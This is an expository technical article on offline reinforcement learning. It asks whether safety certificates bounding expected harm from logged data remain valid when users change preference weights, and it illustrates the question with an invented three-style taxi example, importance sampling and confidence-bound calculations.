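# Can Safety Constraints Certified on Logged Data Survive a Change of User Preferences?

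## Logged data, safety constraints and preference weights

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that derives decision rules from records of past decisions, without trying anything new on real patients or passengers. Before releasing a new rule, an engineer can use the same records to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the rule will keep some harm below a limit. This check applies only to that rule, but many systems let users decide afterwards how much weight to give each goal, and changing the weights often changes the rule.

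### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state (such as a patient's vital signs or a car's speed and surroundings), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one hospital stay or one trip, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected return, which is the average over all the randomness in an episode.

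Most real decisions have more than one goal. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a version of the model in which every step yields several rewards, one per objective. A policy then has several expected returns, J₁(π) to J_d(π), and there may be no fact about which of two policies is better: one is faster, the other smoother. Scalarization settles the matter by combining the returns into one score, most simply a weighted sum:

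J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + w_dJ_d(π)

The preference weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Write π_w for the policy with the highest score at weights w.

The records come from a logging policy, b, which is whatever policy was in force at the time, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors or last year's software. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the rewards and any harm that followed. The dataset, D, has n records and shows only what happened after the actions that b chose. Coverage is how often the data contain the situations and actions that a given policy would produce, and it limits what anyone can learn from D about a policy other than b.

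### Who moves the weights, and why

Hayes and colleagues object to having an engineer choose the weights once and build them in, because the engineer must guess both other people's priorities and how a change in the weights will change behaviour. For instance, doubling the weight on power output in a power plant does not necessarily double the power. People also change their minds. A traveller who normally wants the cheap route may want the reliable one on the day of an important meeting. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) adds that picking weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. These are all reasons to let users adjust the weights after release.

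In intensive care, the user can be a clinician. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, used the records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The other subtracted 10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar state. The weights represent how far a clinician will depart from common practice for a better estimated chance of survival. The user chooses the weights before the algorithm computes a policy for them. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, wanted clinicians to be able to set the weights on survival and length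 of stay at the time of use, because a policy trained for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is not optimized for 0.5 and 0.5.

A passenger may also want to change how a car drives mid-journey. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single driving model that takes weights on speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness as an input, so its style can change without retraining. On the same right turn in a simulator, the car peaked at about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Its peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² under the aggressive setting and 0.9 m/s² under the comfortable one.

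Tesla sells a coarser control of this kind. Its drivers choose among five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", that govern speed and how often the car overtakes or changes lanes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The car's behaviour under a given profile has also changed between software updates, so a profile's name does not reliably identify the driving policy.

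In recommender systems, the operator usually sets the preference weights. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, describe the weighted sum as by far the most common way for a platform to combine clicks, shares, viewing time and other signals into one ranking score. Twitter published its exact weights. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues expect the best weights to drift over time, which gives the operator a reason to keep changing them.

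Hayes and colleagues distinguish all such changes from changes in the environment. When a user changes the preference weights, the patients, roads and videos stay the same, but the policy may change.

### A cost with a limit

Safety can be treated as one more weighted objective, as in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), where the weights trade safety against time and energy. But then anyone who can set the weights can make the vehicle less safe. Surmann and colleagues avoided this by putting penalties for collisions and for leaving the road into a fixed core reward that the passenger's weights do not affect. This is better, but the best-scoring policy will still accept some collisions if the gain elsewhere is big enough, and nothing in the score fixes how many.

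A constraint instead gives each step a cost c and admits only policies whose expected total cost J_c(π) is within a limit τ, so that J_c(π) ≤ τ. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, use insulin dosing to show which goals can be traded off and which should be constraints. A patient may reasonably trade keeping blood sugar near its ideal level against injecting little insulin. Dangerously low blood sugar can kill, so they add the constraint that a new dosing policy must not make it more prevalent than the physician's original policy did. They also point out that a limit is more practical for users to specify than a penalty, because it comes in units they understand, such as a share of trips, while the right size for a penalty depends on facts about the problem that they seldom have.

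The cost J_c(π) contains no w. A user who moves the weights can therefore change the expected harm only by changing which policy runs.

### Three driving styles

In a small invented example, a driverless taxi service has three driving styles: A (gentle), B (brisk) and C (aggressive). All trips are alike, so there is only one state and one decision per trip. The cost of a trip is 1 if a passenger is harmed and 0 otherwise, so J_c(π) is the chance of harm per trip. The harm rates are far higher than any real car's, to keep the arithmetic readable.

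| Style | Probability under b | Expected records out of 10,000 | Speed score | Comfort score | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 9,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.09 | 900 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The limit is τ = 0.10, so the last column shows that A and B are safe and C is not. The certifier, the person who has to vouch for a policy, can't see that column. They have only the n = 10,000 records, which include about a hundred trips driven in style C, perhaps 15 of them harmful.

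The rider has one control, a weight w on speed, which leaves 1 − w for comfort. The scores are:

- A: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w
- B: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w
- C: 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

A and B tie at w = 1/3, where 0.9 − 0.7w = 0.7 − 0.1w. B and C tie at w = 2/3, where 0.7 − 0.1w = 0.1 + 0.8w. So π_w is style A for w below 1/3, B for w between 1/3 and 2/3, and C for w above 2/3.

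The car's behaviour changes in jumps as the rider moves the control. Every setting from 0.34 to 0.66 gives the same trip. Moving the control to 0.67 switches the car from B to C and raises the chance of harm from 0.06 to 0.15, but nothing on the control marks where this happens.

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is a statement, computed from data, that a named policy meets the constraint. The usual shorthand is

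Pr(J_c(π) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 in the taxi example. The shorthand is easy to misread. The policy is fixed and so is the environment, which makes J_c(π) a fixed number, even if nobody knows it. Style C has a cost of 0.15 whatever the records show. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about any given solution: it either is safe or is not, so the probability that it is safe can only be 0 or 1.

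The probability is over possible datasets, since another 10,000 trips logged under the same policy b would have produced somewhat different records. Suppose the certifier can compute from D an upper bound U(D) on the cost such that J_c(π) ≤ U(D) for at least a share 1 − δ of the datasets that b might have produced. The certifier issues a certificate when U(D) ≤ τ and otherwise declines. A certificate is false only if U(D) ≤ τ but J_c(π) > τ. In that case J_c(π) > U(D), so the bound has failed, which happens for at most a share δ of datasets. The hard part is finding a U that meets this guarantee without being too high to be useful.

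For style C, this means a certifier with δ = 0.05 would issue a certificate for at most about 5 in 100 such datasets, and all of those certificates would be false. For style B, any certificate is true, and the only question is how often the data suffice to issue one. The number δ limits how often the method errs across datasets, which is different from the share of issued certificates that are wrong. The share of trips that end in harm is a separate quantity, which τ concerns.

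Thomas and colleagues instead write the statement as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is a learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is a measure that is positive when behaviour is undesirable. With g(π) = J_c(π) − τ, this is the same constraint, except that the policy now also depends on the data and is therefore random too. Satija and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, holding the dataset fixed and treating the true environment as uncertain. This is closer to what a hospital would like to know, but it requires prior beliefs about which environments are plausible.

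Every form of this certificate applies to an average. If the taxi service drove half its trips in style A and half in style C, its expected cost would be 0.085, which meets the limit, but every passenger on a C trip would still face a risk of 0.15. Averaging over situations can hide high risks in the same way. A policy that harms 3 per cent of passengers on dry roads and 50 per cent on wet roads has an expected cost of 0.077 if one trip in ten is wet, which also meets the limit. Hayes and colleagues raise this issue for medicine, where patients care about the result of their own treatment and much less about the average over many patients.

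In longer episodes, the same expected cost can come with different probabilities that something goes wrong. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that research on safe reinforcement learning commonly limits the expected total cost, while a roboticist often wants to limit the probability of a collision during an episode, and that the two limits are not equivalent. Suppose a drone's cost is the number of seconds it spends in a forbidden zone. The expected cost is 0.1 if one flight in a hundred spends ten seconds there, and also if ten flights in a hundred spend one second each, but an intrusion is ten times as likely in the second case. In the taxi example, the expected cost equals the probability of incurring a cost, because each trip has a single cost of 0 or 1.

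*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers both limits on expected cost and stricter rules. Some of the stricter rules require the total cost of every run to stay within the limit with probability 1, and others require the same of the cost of every step. A log alone can hardly show that such rules are met, because even 10,000 trips without an injury are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a harm rate of about 3 in 10,000.

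Suppose the taxi service releases its cars with the control at w = 0.2 and a certificate, computed from D, that π_w meets the limit. At this setting π_w is style A, and the certificate happens to be true. A rider then moves the control to w′. Up to 1/3, the car still drives in style A and the certificate still applies. Beyond that point, the certificate does not cover π_w′, and the certifier, who cannot see the last column of the table, has only D with which to assess it. In general, suppose a method that errs on at most a share δ of datasets has certified from D that J_c(π_w) ≤ τ. Given D and this certificate, for which other weights w′ can anyone assert J_c(π_w′) ≤ τ with the same confidence, and under what further assumptions?

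## How a change of weights takes a policy beyond the data

New weights can leave the policy unchanged, replace it, or alter the constraint. The effect on an existing certificate depends on which of these occurs.

### What the new weights change

Suppose the taxi company keeps every car in style A and changes only the weights in its scoring formula. Going from w = 0.2 to w = 0.5 lowers A's score from 0.76 to 0.55, but the cars drive as before. J_c(π) contains no w, so the certificate for A still holds, with the same δ. It also holds if an engineer re-optimizes for the new weights and gets the same policy. The engineer can check that the two policies match by comparing their action probabilities, without new data.

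More often the weights determine the policy. Either an engineer re-optimizes the policy for w′, or a preference-conditioned policy, like that of Surmann and colleagues, takes the user's setting as an input. If π_w′ and π_w choose different actions in every state, the bound J_c(π_w) ≤ τ places no limit on J_c(π_w′), and the certifier has to use D to certify π_w′ separately.

Weights can also enter the constraint. An operator might require a new policy to be no worse than the logging policy on the user's own weighted sum:

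w₁(J₁(π) − J₁(b)) + … + w_d(J_d(π) − J_d(b)) ≥ 0

Changing w then changes the requirement, so a policy that stays the same can go from meeting it to failing it. The requirement is also a poor safeguard, because Satija and colleagues show with two objectives that a large gain in one can keep the sum positive while the other gets worse.

In the taxi example, let the safety score be 1 minus the chance of harm. The logging policy b has an average speed score of 0.243 and a chance of harm of 0.025, while style C has 0.9 and 0.15. If the weight on speed is u and the weight on safety is 1 − u, style C fails the weighted requirement at u = 0.1 but meets it for every u above about 0.16, even though it harms six times as many passengers as b. A rider who asks for a little more speed therefore also relaxes the safety rule, probably without knowing it.

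Satija and colleagues avoid this by using the weights only in the objective and constraining each return separately. Because the weights are non-negative, a policy that is no worse than b on every return also passes the weighted test, whatever the weights.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

The jumps in the taxi example are typical of optimal policies, and the reason is geometric. The occupancy measure of a policy, μ^π, is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

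μ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses the standard fact that a policy's return is the sum of μ^π(s, a)r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Returns and costs are therefore linear in μ^π. The possible occupancy measures also obey linear rules. No share can be negative, and the time spent in each state has to match the flow into it from the starting point and from other states. Together these rules define a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. With a single state and three driving styles, it is a triangle whose corners are pure A, pure B and pure C, and every other point is a mixture.

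A weighted sum of returns is also linear, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though neighbouring points sometimes tie with it. For long-run average costs, Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and that policies at adjacent corners choose different actions in exactly one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, have a similar result for discounted returns, which holds for almost all environments in which every state is a possible starting point. Changing the weights changes the direction in which the weighted sum increases. The same corner stays best over a range of weights, and outside that range a different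 corner is best.

A difference in one state can change almost everything that follows, for example if that state is a junction where the car chooses between the motorway and the side streets. Luo and Pappas also prove that every Pareto-optimal corner is the best policy for some set of positive weights. (A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on all objectives and better on one.) A user with full control of the weights can therefore reach all of these policies, including any that are nothing like b.

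The optimal policy can change abruptly while the best achievable score barely moves. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper mainly about training language models, proves two results about Markov decision processes that explain this. If the reward changes by at most ε everywhere, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). But where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a very simple case in which the reward is c times the agent's position. The agent should go right for every positive c and left for every negative one, so the optimal policy changes only when c changes sign. In the taxi example, the best score rises only from 0.634 to 0.636 as the car switches from B to C.

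Engineers can smooth out the jump with entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the objective. Xu proves that this makes the policy change gradually with the reward, though it lowers performance somewhat. In the taxi example, a bonus of strength 0.1 would make the car choose each style with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1). The chance of harm would then rise from about 0.084 at w = 0.6 to 0.108 at w = 0.7, instead of jumping from 0.06 to 0.15. The drawback for the certifier is that the policy now changes with every movement of the control, so no range of settings shares one policy and one certificate.

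### How far a policy lies from the data

The concentrability coefficient measures how poorly the data cover a policy. Ko and colleagues define it as

C^π = max over (s, a) of μ^π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a)

where μ_D(s, a) is the probability that a record in the data has state s and action a. The logging policy itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that spends time somewhere the data never go has an infinite one.

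In the taxi example, a policy that always uses one style has a coefficient of 1 divided by that style's probability under b. The last two columns below are instead for a trip with ten separate choices of style, where b makes each choice with the same probabilities as before.

| Style | Probability under b | C^π | Importance weight of ten identical choices | Expected trips of this kind in 10,000 |
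|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3,487 |
| B | 0.09 | 11 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000035 |
| C | 0.01 | 100 | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

For a single choice, the number of records that bear on the policy is the total number divided by C^π. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar limit on learning in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). In problems with one state, if the best policy's coefficient C* is at least 2, no method can guarantee a shortfall from that policy smaller than about √(C*/N), where N is the number of records. A rider who moves the control from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the best policy's coefficient from 11 to 100, so the same precision takes about nine times as many records.

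Many proofs in offline reinforcement learning assume a single cap on this ratio for all policies, which would cover every setting of the weights. Satija and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because it is unclear how to estimate the cap in practice and because the cap can be huge or infinite when b leaves parts of the environment unexplored. Assuming a finite coefficient for one policy is weaker, but the assumption has to hold for the policy that the new weights produce.

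Data can cover everything the target policy does in the long run and still not be enough to guarantee a good policy. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) constructs examples of this for problems in which the return is a long-run average. In these examples, no algorithm can guarantee a policy within 1/2 of the best, however many records it has.

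The ten-choice columns of the table show the effect of making ten decisions in a row. The importance weight of a sequence, ρ, is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under b, so it is the product of the ratios at each step. For B this is 11.1¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. A log of 10,000 trips will almost certainly not contain one driven in style B from start to finish.

C^π does not have to grow this way, because it counts visits to state-action pairs and ignores how the policy reached them. If each choice of style leaves the road and the traffic as they were, B's coefficient is still 11 after ten steps. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can help. Unbiased estimates of a policy's return can have a variance that grows exponentially with episode length. By first estimating a model of the environment from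 the records, Ren and colleagues get an error of about 1/√(K·d_m), where K is the number of episodes and d_m is the smallest probability with which any state-action pair appears in the data. This error hardly depends on episode length.

But d_m can itself shrink exponentially, for example when a state is reachable only by making ten particular choices in a row. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, even with the best logging policy that can be chosen before seeing any data, finding a policy within ε of the optimal one can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. Here A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps per episode. With three actions, ten steps and at least eleven states, the first factor is already 59,049. Starting from a nearly optimal logging policy does not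 remove the problem, but it is manageable when there are few states or few steps.

### Two worlds with the same data

So far the problem has been too few records, but if b never takes an action, no number of records is enough. The argument below uses a modified taxi log in which b drives in style A with probability 0.91, in style B with probability 0.09 and never in style C.

1. Imagine two worlds that differ only in style C. In the safe world C harms 5 per cent of passengers, and in the unsafe world it harms 15 per cent. Styles A and B are the same in both.
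2. Every record comes from a trip in style A or B, so any given dataset is exactly as probable in one world as in the other.
3. A test takes a dataset and either passes C or declines. Since the datasets are equally probable, the test passes C equally often in both worlds. Call this probability p.
4. In the unsafe world, every pass is a false certificate. A method that errs on at most a share δ of datasets must therefore have p ≤ δ.
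5. It follows that p ≤ δ in the safe world too.

With δ = 0.05, the method will certify a perfectly safe style at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying at random with probability 0.05. This limit holds for any number of records and any test. An earlier certificate for style A does not help, because the certifier computed it from the same D.

Very low coverage is nearly as bad as none. If b takes C with probability 10⁻⁵, the chance that 10,000 records contain no trip in style C is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. The two worlds can then produce different data only in the remaining 10 per cent or so of cases, so a test with δ = 0.05 passes a safe C at most about 15 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of seeing even one trip in style C requires about 300,000 records, and one trip gives very little information about a rate of harm.

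In statistics, overlap means that every action has a positive probability in every situation. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes structural violations, where the probability is exactly zero, from practical ones, where it is positive but so small that the sample has few or no cases. Only structural violations rule out an answer even with unlimited data, but a certifier with 10,000 records may not be able to tell which kind they have.

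Many proofs of limits on offline learning construct two problems that produce similar datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues use two one-state problems that differ in an action the logging policy takes with probability 1/C*, so the data hardly distinguish them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) constructs two environments with linear structure whose datasets look alike, and shows that no policy learned from the data can do well in both.

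### Assumptions that get round the argument

The argument works because the data on A and B don't limit what the harm rate of C can be. A certifier can avoid the conclusion only by ruling out some of these possibilities in advance.

The mildest assumption is that the cost has known limits, as it does when harm either happens or does not. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part that comes from actions the logging policy sometimes takes and a part that comes from actions it never takes. It estimates the first part from the data and bounds the second by assuming the best and worst possible values. Economists call this partial identification, because the result is an interval that does not shrink to a point even with unlimited data. The version that uses only known limits goes back to Charles Manski's work in 1990.

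Suppose a taxi policy uses C on a share q of its trips and B on the rest, and b never uses C. Even if the certifier knew B's harm rate exactly, they could only say that the policy's harm rate lies between 0.06(1 − q) and 0.06(1 − q) + q. The upper end stays within the limit of 0.10 if q is below about 0.043, so the company can safely allow an untried style on about 4 per cent of trips with no further assumption about it. For a policy that always drives in style C, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

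Susmann and colleagues find the same pattern in medical data, where they estimate the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the width of their interval equals the share of people who lack overlap. They also apply the worst case to people whose probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1. This widens the interval but removes the noisiest estimates, and in simulations that included such people, their intervals were narrower and more reliable than the usual ones. A certifier may likewise do better to treat a very rare action as if it were absent from the log.

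Smoothness is a stronger assumption. Khan and colleagues assume that the expected outcome of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations, so each logged outcome limits the expected outcome of the same action in nearby situations. Suppose the log has aggressive driving only at speeds up to 50 km/h, with a harm rate of 0.04 at 50 km/h. If L is 0.002 per km/h, the harm rate at 70 km/h is at most 0.08 and the policy passes, but if L is 0.004, the harm rate could be as high as 0.12.

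Khan and colleagues tried this on click records from Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had picked the articles at random. They kept only the records that matched a policy of withholding some articles from some users, then estimated the click rate for policies that withhold articles from fewer users. Between 4.3 and 16.8 per cent of the data points lacked overlap. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than those that used only the known limits on the outcome. The intervals narrowed least where the most points lacked overlap, which is where a certifier would most want them to narrow. A fitted model used on its own overestimated the click rate.

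The log can show that L is at least a certain size, but not how large it is, because the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no records. A false L can also be consistent with a small sample. In a second experiment by Khan and colleagues, the fitted model was consistent with L = 2 in practically all samples of 1,000 records, but in only about 11 per cent of samples of 10,000. They suggest finding the largest L at which the policy would still be acceptable, then asking whether the true L could be larger. This seems the honest approach, but it makes the certificate depend on a judgement that cannot be checked against the data. Their guarantee also holds only as the number of records grows without limit, so it does not yet provide a certificate with a stated δ at n = 10,000. They leave confidence intervals under smoothness to future work.

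In some cases it is enough to know the direction in which harm changes, for example that it never falls as speed rises. Khan and colleagues include such monotonicity assumptions in their framework. But these assumptions give an upper limit on harm only if the log contains something riskier than the new policy. A rider who turns the control towards speed makes that less likely, because the new policy becomes faster.

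Assuming a linear structure allows much stronger conclusions about policies beyond the data, but they can be wrong. In the taxi example, a certifier might assume that the harm rate is a linear function of the speed score. Styles A and B have speed scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and harm rates of 0.02 and 0.06, so the certifier would infer that the harm rate is one tenth of the speed score. For style C, with a speed score of 0.9, this gives a harm rate of 0.09, which is within the limit, but the true rate is 0.15. More trips in styles A and B would only make the certifier more confident of the wrong answer.

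*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) has a theorem about this kind of error, which arises when a fitted model has to predict an action's outcomes in situations where the data contain few or no records of that action. Earlier work on limited overlap had mostly studied the variance of importance-weighted estimates. A wrong model is more dangerous for a certifier, because high variance at least shows up as a wide interval. Even a correct assumption about structure may be too weak. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves limits for methods that approximate value functions, which give the expected return from each state. The proofs construct families of environments that an algorithm must tell apart to do well, but cannot reliably tell apart using the dataset.

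A known model of the environment removes the need for coverage. If the company has a simulator with the right probabilities, it can compute J_c(π_w′) for any weights without the log. But the certificate is then only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulated tyres always grip as they do on dry roads, the certificate is no evidence of safety in rain, and the size of the error may be unknown.

Intervals of this kind can also guide the choice of policy. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) estimates upper and lower bounds for each action in each situation and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case risk. Its guarantee requires valid bounds, so it still depends on the assumptions behind them being true.

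The remaining option is to evaluate a policy that the log can support instead of the one the new weights call for. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that do this, such as evaluating a policy that shifts the logging policy's probabilities moderately and never introduces an untried action. Evaluating such a policy requires none of the assumptions about untried actions, but the policy may be quite different from what the user asked for.

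## Bounding the cost of an untried policy from logs

If b sometimes takes the actions that a new policy would take, the certifier can bound the new policy's cost without assuming anything about how harm varies across actions. The usual method, high-confidence off-policy evaluation, multiplies each logged cost by its importance weight ρ, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error. The certifier can run the same calculation for π_w′ as for π_w, though the margin may be much larger.

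### Weighting the records

Take a problem with one decision per episode. A record with state s and action a has importance weight ρ = π(a|s)/b(a|s), and the estimate of J_c(π) is the average of ρc over the log. For a record logged in state s, the expected value of ρc is

Σ_a b(a|s) · [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] · E[c | s, a] = Σ_a π(a|s) E[c | s, a]

The logging probabilities cancel, but the sum on the left covers only actions that b sometimes takes. The two sides are equal if b has full support for π, meaning that b gives positive probability to every action π might take. The sum is then the expected cost of π in that state, and averaging over states gives J_c(π). The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its average over all possible datasets is the true value.

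Suppose we use the taxi log to evaluate a policy that always drives in style C. Each logged trip in style C has weight 1/0.01 = 100, and every other trip has weight 0. If 15 of the 10,000 trips were in style C and harmful, the estimated share of harmful trips under this policy is 15 × 100/10,000 = 0.15.

In longer episodes, the probability of a whole sequence also depends on how the environment moves between states. These probabilities are the same under π and b, so they cancel too, and the certifier needs no model of the environment. Write ρ₁:t for the product of the action ratios over the first t steps. The trajectory-wise estimate from one episode of H steps is

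ρ₁:H · (c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ^(H−1) c_H)

Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that later actions can't change a cost that has already occurred. It weights each cost only by the actions up to that point:

ρ₁:1 c₁ + γ ρ₁:2 c₂ + … + γ^(H−1) ρ₁:H c_H

Trajectory-wise and per-decision estimates are both unbiased under full support, but per-decision estimates usually vary less. Thomas (2015) compared them in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on a small grid world with episodes of up to 100 steps and returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. From 500,000 episodes of random movement, both methods estimated a better policy's return at 0.900, correct to three decimal places. The trajectory-wise estimates from individual episodes ranged from almost 0 to 68, with about 70 per cent close to 0, while the per-decision estimates ranged from 0.80 to 1.60.

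Self-normalized importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. With C_i for the total cost of episode i, the estimate is

Σ_i ρ_i C_i / Σ_i ρ_i

The weighted importance sampling estimate can never fall outside the range of the logged costs, and it usually varies much less than the ordinary importance sampling estimate, but it is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is simply that episode's cost under the logging policy b. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) explains that the estimate starts at the value of b and moves towards the new policy's value as the data grow. If the new policy is more dangerous than b, this bias makes it look safer than it is.

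The doubly robust estimator adds a fitted model ĉ(s, a) of the expected cost. For one decision it is

Σ_a π(a|s) ĉ(s, a) + ρ · (c − ĉ(s, a))

The first term is the model's prediction for π, and the second corrects it with the weighted prediction error. With the right weights the result is unbiased even if the model is poor, and a good model reduces the variance. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

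V_t = Σ_a π(a|s_t) q̂(s_t, a) + ρ_t · (c_t + γV_(t+1) − q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here ρ_t is the ratio for step t alone and q̂ is the predicted total cost from that step on. A good model removes only the variance that comes from b's choice of actions. In the taxi example, even a perfect model lowers the variance of the weighted cost for style C only from about 15 to 12.75, because most of the variance comes from the randomness of harm. Jiang and Li also point out that neither the model nor the policy may depend on the records used for the estimate, which is why many algorithms test a candidate policy on held-out data.

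### Adding a margin

An unbiased estimate is not enough to certify a policy, because it can meet the limit by chance. The log should contain about 15 harmful trips in style C, but about 12 per cent of datasets will contain 10 or fewer. In those datasets the estimate is at most 0.10, so a certifier who compared it directly with the limit would pass C.

Concentration inequalities limit how far an average of independent values is likely to fall from its expected value. Let X_i = ρ_i c_i be the weighted costs, X̄ their average and M the largest value that any of them could take. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

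J_c(π) ≤ X̄ + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, also uses the sample variance V:

J_c(π) ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Dividing M by about n instead of √n helps a great deal when large weights are possible but rare. Both inequalities hold for any number of records, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

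For a policy that always uses one style, M is 1 divided by that style's probability under b. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the average bounds are approximately as follows.

| Style | M | Hoeffding margin | Hoeffding upper bound | Empirical Bernstein upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| B | 11 | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.092 |
| C | 100 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.34 |

Hoeffding's inequality certifies only A at the limit of 0.10. Its bound for C is above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality certifies A, but it certifies B in only about 81 per cent of datasets because B's bound is so close to the limit. It certifies C only if the log contains no harmful trip in style C, which has a chance of about 3 in 10 million.

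That is much stricter than the 5 per cent the certifier was willing to accept, because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. With only one state, the certifier could instead count harmful trips among the hundred or so in style C and use an exact binomial bound, which would be about 0.22 for 15 harmful trips in 100. So the loose inequality is not the only reason C fails.

Checking several constraints need not loosen each bound much. *SNPL* (2025), which studies policy improvement with several objectives, combines the empirical Bernstein inequality with a union bound, dividing the accepted risk among the statements that must all be true. If the taxi service had two constraints and gave each a δ of 0.025, B's expected bound would rise only from 0.092 to about 0.095. Testing many policies on one log requires the same kind of correction.

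### Long episodes and truncated weights

In long episodes, M is a product of many ratios, and it can be so large that both inequalities become useless. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, got round this for lower bounds on a non-negative return. Cutting off the upper tail of a distribution can only lower its mean. A lower bound on the mean of the truncated values is therefore also a lower bound on the original mean. Let X_i now be the weighted return of episode i, and let Y_i = min(X_i, κ) for some threshold κ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

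J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7κ ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and V_Y are the mean and sample variance of the truncated values. M has disappeared and κ has taken its place. If κ is too high the last term is large, and if it is too low the truncation throws away too much of the return. The threshold must not depend on the records in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to compute the bound.

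The comparison of four inequalities used the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The data contained 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. A weighted return could exceed a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
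| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated weights | 0.154 |

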